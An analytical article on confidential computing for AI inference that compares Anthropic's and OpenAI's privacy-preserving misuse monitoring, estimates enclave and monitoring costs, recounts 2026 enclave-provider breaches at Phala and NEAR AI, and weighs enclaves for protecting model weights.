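Enterprise Frontier Safeguards change who holds data at rest, but they do not hide data in use. Anthropic's servers still decrypt each prompt to run the model, and its monitoring software still has to read the logs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Private Safety Processing also does not hide data in use when a customer uses it without an enclave.

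| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| Who receives a warning | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may share content with OpenAI |
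| Are prompts hidden while the model runs? | No | No |

*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as moving from a promise not to look at data to systems in which they cannot see it. That description fits OpenAI's Private Inference, which uses enclaves, but not Anthropic's system. A bank that adopts Anthropic's system gains control over a month of stored conversations, but it still has to trust Anthropic and its cloud partners with each prompt while the model processes it.

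### The cost of monitoring what nobody may read

Benchmarks of enclaves leave out the work of detecting misuse, which a provider has to reorganise once its staff can no longer read prompts.

Part of this cost is computing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitoring model needs 2% as much computation per token as the main model. If it reads each token once, it adds 2% overhead, similar to that of a well-configured enclave. If it rereads the last 30 days of traffic every day, it reads each token 30 times and adds 60%. A provider would avoid this by storing and comparing short summaries or risk scores, but it could then miss a pattern that the summaries left out. The monitor's design can therefore affect overhead more than the encryption does.

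False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose 10 of every million sessions involve serious misuse, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. It would then raise about 1,009 alarms per million sessions, fewer than 1% of them real. Staff who can read the sessions can dismiss most of the false alarms. A provider that sees only a category and a severity has to rely on the customer's answer or risk cutting off innocent users.

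In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that privacy and safety can support each other and that safety does not require broad access to user data. Tetali proposes basing safeguards on encryption, enclaves and attestation. An attestation can identify the monitoring software as well as the model's software, so a customer could confirm that a program checks its prompts and that no person can read them. Google's system for training keyboard models already works similarly, since its key service releases data only to programs on a public list.

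Private Safety Processing should catch more than OpenAI's earlier filters for zero-retention customers, which judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios an example of what those filters could miss: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A defender might ask either question, and only the combination looks suspicious. However, Private Safety Processing gives the provider less evidence than Anthropic's original rule, under which a trained reviewer could read a flagged conversation.

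Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, describes the same trade-off in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia thinks the system is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. Any system that detects behaviour over time has to store some information, so customers need to know what it keeps. Gogia adds that zero retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer.

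Moving that work to the customer makes sense when a thief is using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to know and can act. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the warning would go only to the suspect. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI can suspend an account based on its limited alert. Anthropic can reduce the danger by choosing which organisations are eligible. A small company with no security team would struggle under either system.

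The law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so when its software flags an image as such, the company keeps the image for manual review, even for zero-retention customers. An enclave that accepts images would presumably need an exception for flagged images, and customers would want to know exactly what it covers.

### Cohere and OpenAI run models in enclaves

Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, its hosting service for businesses, in September 2026. In the encrypted version, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors. Cohere says customers do not have to trust Cohere, the cloud provider or the network. They still have to trust the software in the virtual machine, most of which they can inspect, and some closed-source firmware from the hardware makers.

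Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the attestation-checking service as independent. That service is Intel Trust Authority, so on Intel machines, Intel both makes the chip and checks its attestations. The check protects a customer from Cohere but adds little protection against a mistake by Intel.

Cohere has less reason than Anthropic to worry about being unable to read prompts. Anthropic applied its retention rule only to its most capable models, because those are the most useful to attackers. A company with less capable models gives up less safety when it stops reading prompts, while its business customers may value the privacy just as much. This difference in the need for monitoring may explain why Cohere offered enclaves before Anthropic and OpenAI did.

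OpenAI announced its plans for private inference at its developer conference on 29 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the start of testing on 25 November. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay protected inside isolated hardware that customers can verify through attestation. OpenAI calls the service an alpha, or early test version, and has not announced a price. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that works on ChatGPT, the service for developers and future consumer devices, and aims to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI".

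Capacity seems to be limiting the rollout. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) quotes Shekar, the OpenAI employee in charge of the test, as writing that the company is acquiring confidential-computing capacity in order to expand. The remark includes no figures, so it does not show how large any shortage is. A shortage would be unsurprising, because older GPUs have no confidential mode and cannot run the service.

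A small private service also costs more per token because it cannot freely share machines with the ordinary service. The GPU in the earlier example costs $3 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens in that time. If ordinary traffic keeps it 80% busy, a million tokens cost $0.38. If a separate group of confidential GPUs is only 40% busy because few customers use it, and encryption reduces its throughput by 3%, a million tokens cost $0.77. Nearly all of the increase comes from idle time. The cost per token falls as more customers join, which gives a provider a reason to start with a few large buyers.

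OpenAI's other prices suggest that some customers would pay for a slower or more expensive private service. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a report on the September conference, lists an option that runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster for six times the price, and another model that comes close to Astra for a fifth of the price. Customers who already choose between prices this far apart could consider a private version that costs 10% or even 50% more. Enclave overhead is therefore probably not what kept OpenAI out of this market until late 2026.

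The reason Altman gives is that better privacy will make the strongest models useful for more work. OpenAI also has a legal reason to want less access to conversations. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. A provider that neither keeps chats nor can decrypt them has nothing readable to produce. The November test does little to reduce this legal exposure, because it is for businesses and the chats in that case were users' chats. OpenAI's zero-retention terms also exclude its consumer plans, including the paid ones.

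### Small providers and their share of the open market

Specialists such as Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil sell inference that runs in enclaves. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to competing providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) puts the combined share of enclave-based providers on OpenRouter at 0.5% or less, which is at most about 125 billion tokens a day.

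That share is small enough to count as evidence, but it does not measure the effect of overhead. The models listed on Phala's site, such as GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, have downloadable weights. Customers who want Claude or GPT cannot get them from a company without the weights, however fast its enclaves are. The figure also misses some demand. A marketplace can read customers' prompts unless they are encrypted all the way to the enclave, so the most cautious customers have a reason to buy directly from the provider. A better test would compare demand for the same open model at the same price, with and without an enclave.

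An enclave provider can quickly lose its traffic for reasons unrelated to speed, as events in November 2026 showed. The security researcher HD Moore placed fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. After some were used, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Phala had been receiving about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, or 32% to 60% of the most that Miller estimated all enclave providers could have carried, but it received none after 11 November.

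Phala's enclaves should have prevented the leak, but the affected server was running in a developer bypass mode that turned the protection off. An outside developer had already reported production traffic passing through software in this mode. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Phala's researchers, Yin and Wang, had shown that a carefully adjusted enclave runs about 10% slower, but this low overhead doesn't help customers whose prompts reach a server with the protection off.

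NEAR AI's enclave was on and worked as designed, but the software inside it had a flaw. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code through a control function in SGLang, the program that ran the models. NEAR AI had not set a password for that function, and a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let the attacker's request through from outside. An attestation confirms which program is running, but not that the program is secure.

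The NEAR AI breach also shows that speed and security can conflict. The lowest overheads on Blackwell GPUs come from patched versions of large serving programs such as SGLang, and all of that code can read the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise keeping third-party software in the enclave to a minimum. A provider that followed this advice strictly might have to give up some of the software that makes its enclaves fast.

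Buyers could not easily have spotted these problems. Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these providers share, and no rewards for outsiders who report flaws in it. Volunteers do much of the checking. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, noticed the missing password in August but not the two further steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, overlooked a weakness at Venice, a reseller. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers to supposedly encrypted requests.

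This is an extreme form of the used-car problem, because even experts who looked for defects missed some. Yet a professional audit can be inexpensive for a provider of Phala's former size. If an audit costs $200,000 a year and the provider serves 50 billion tokens a day, it adds about 1 cent per million tokens, roughly the same as the 3% slowdown in the earlier example. The providers had put far more visible effort into reducing the slowdown than into audits, perhaps because customers can measure speed themselves.

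### Enclaves for the weights

The decision looks quite different when an enclave protects the weights, because the developer itself benefits. The developer can check its own attestations and does not have to persuade customers of anything. It can also still read prompts to look for misuse, because the system only has to keep the weights from the cloud company and intruders.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, discloses that its chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report that recommended enclaves for the most dangerous models, so its support for the recommendation is not independent. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, RAND's conditions are that the enclave must resist physical attacks, that it must generate and store the key to the weights itself, and that auditors must approve the code in advance.

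Current chips alone do not meet the condition on physical attacks, since Intel and AMD exclude attacks such as TEE.fail from what they promise to prevent. Guards and locked racks help less on rented machines, because the cloud company controls this physical security, and the enclave was supposed to keep that company out.

The condition on keys rules out the most convenient arrangement, in which a cloud company's service stores a customer's keys and releases them only to an approved enclave. Anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the list of approved programs and decrypt the weights. A key service inside the enclave avoids this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves lose their memory when they shut down.

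Overhead could matter more for weights than for prompts. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters, according to the same paper. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 TB. Eight B300 GPUs hold about 2.3 TB, so the model has to span several servers. According to figures cited by Chrapek and colleagues, confidential servers exchange data at less than a tenth of the speed of ordinary ones. With private prompts, a developer can limit the slowdown to customers who pay for the protection, but it has to protect every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one. Protecting the weights from the start would also mean training inside enclaves, where slowdowns are larger.

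Developers have disclosed little about their progress in adopting these safeguards. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted computing for AI chips first among six measures for protecting advanced models, and describes it as still requiring research and investment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present design principles but do not report a deployment. This silence is only weak evidence that nothing is in use, because developers have good reasons not to tell thieves how they guard their weights. Without more disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers have followed RAND's advice, or whether overhead held them back.
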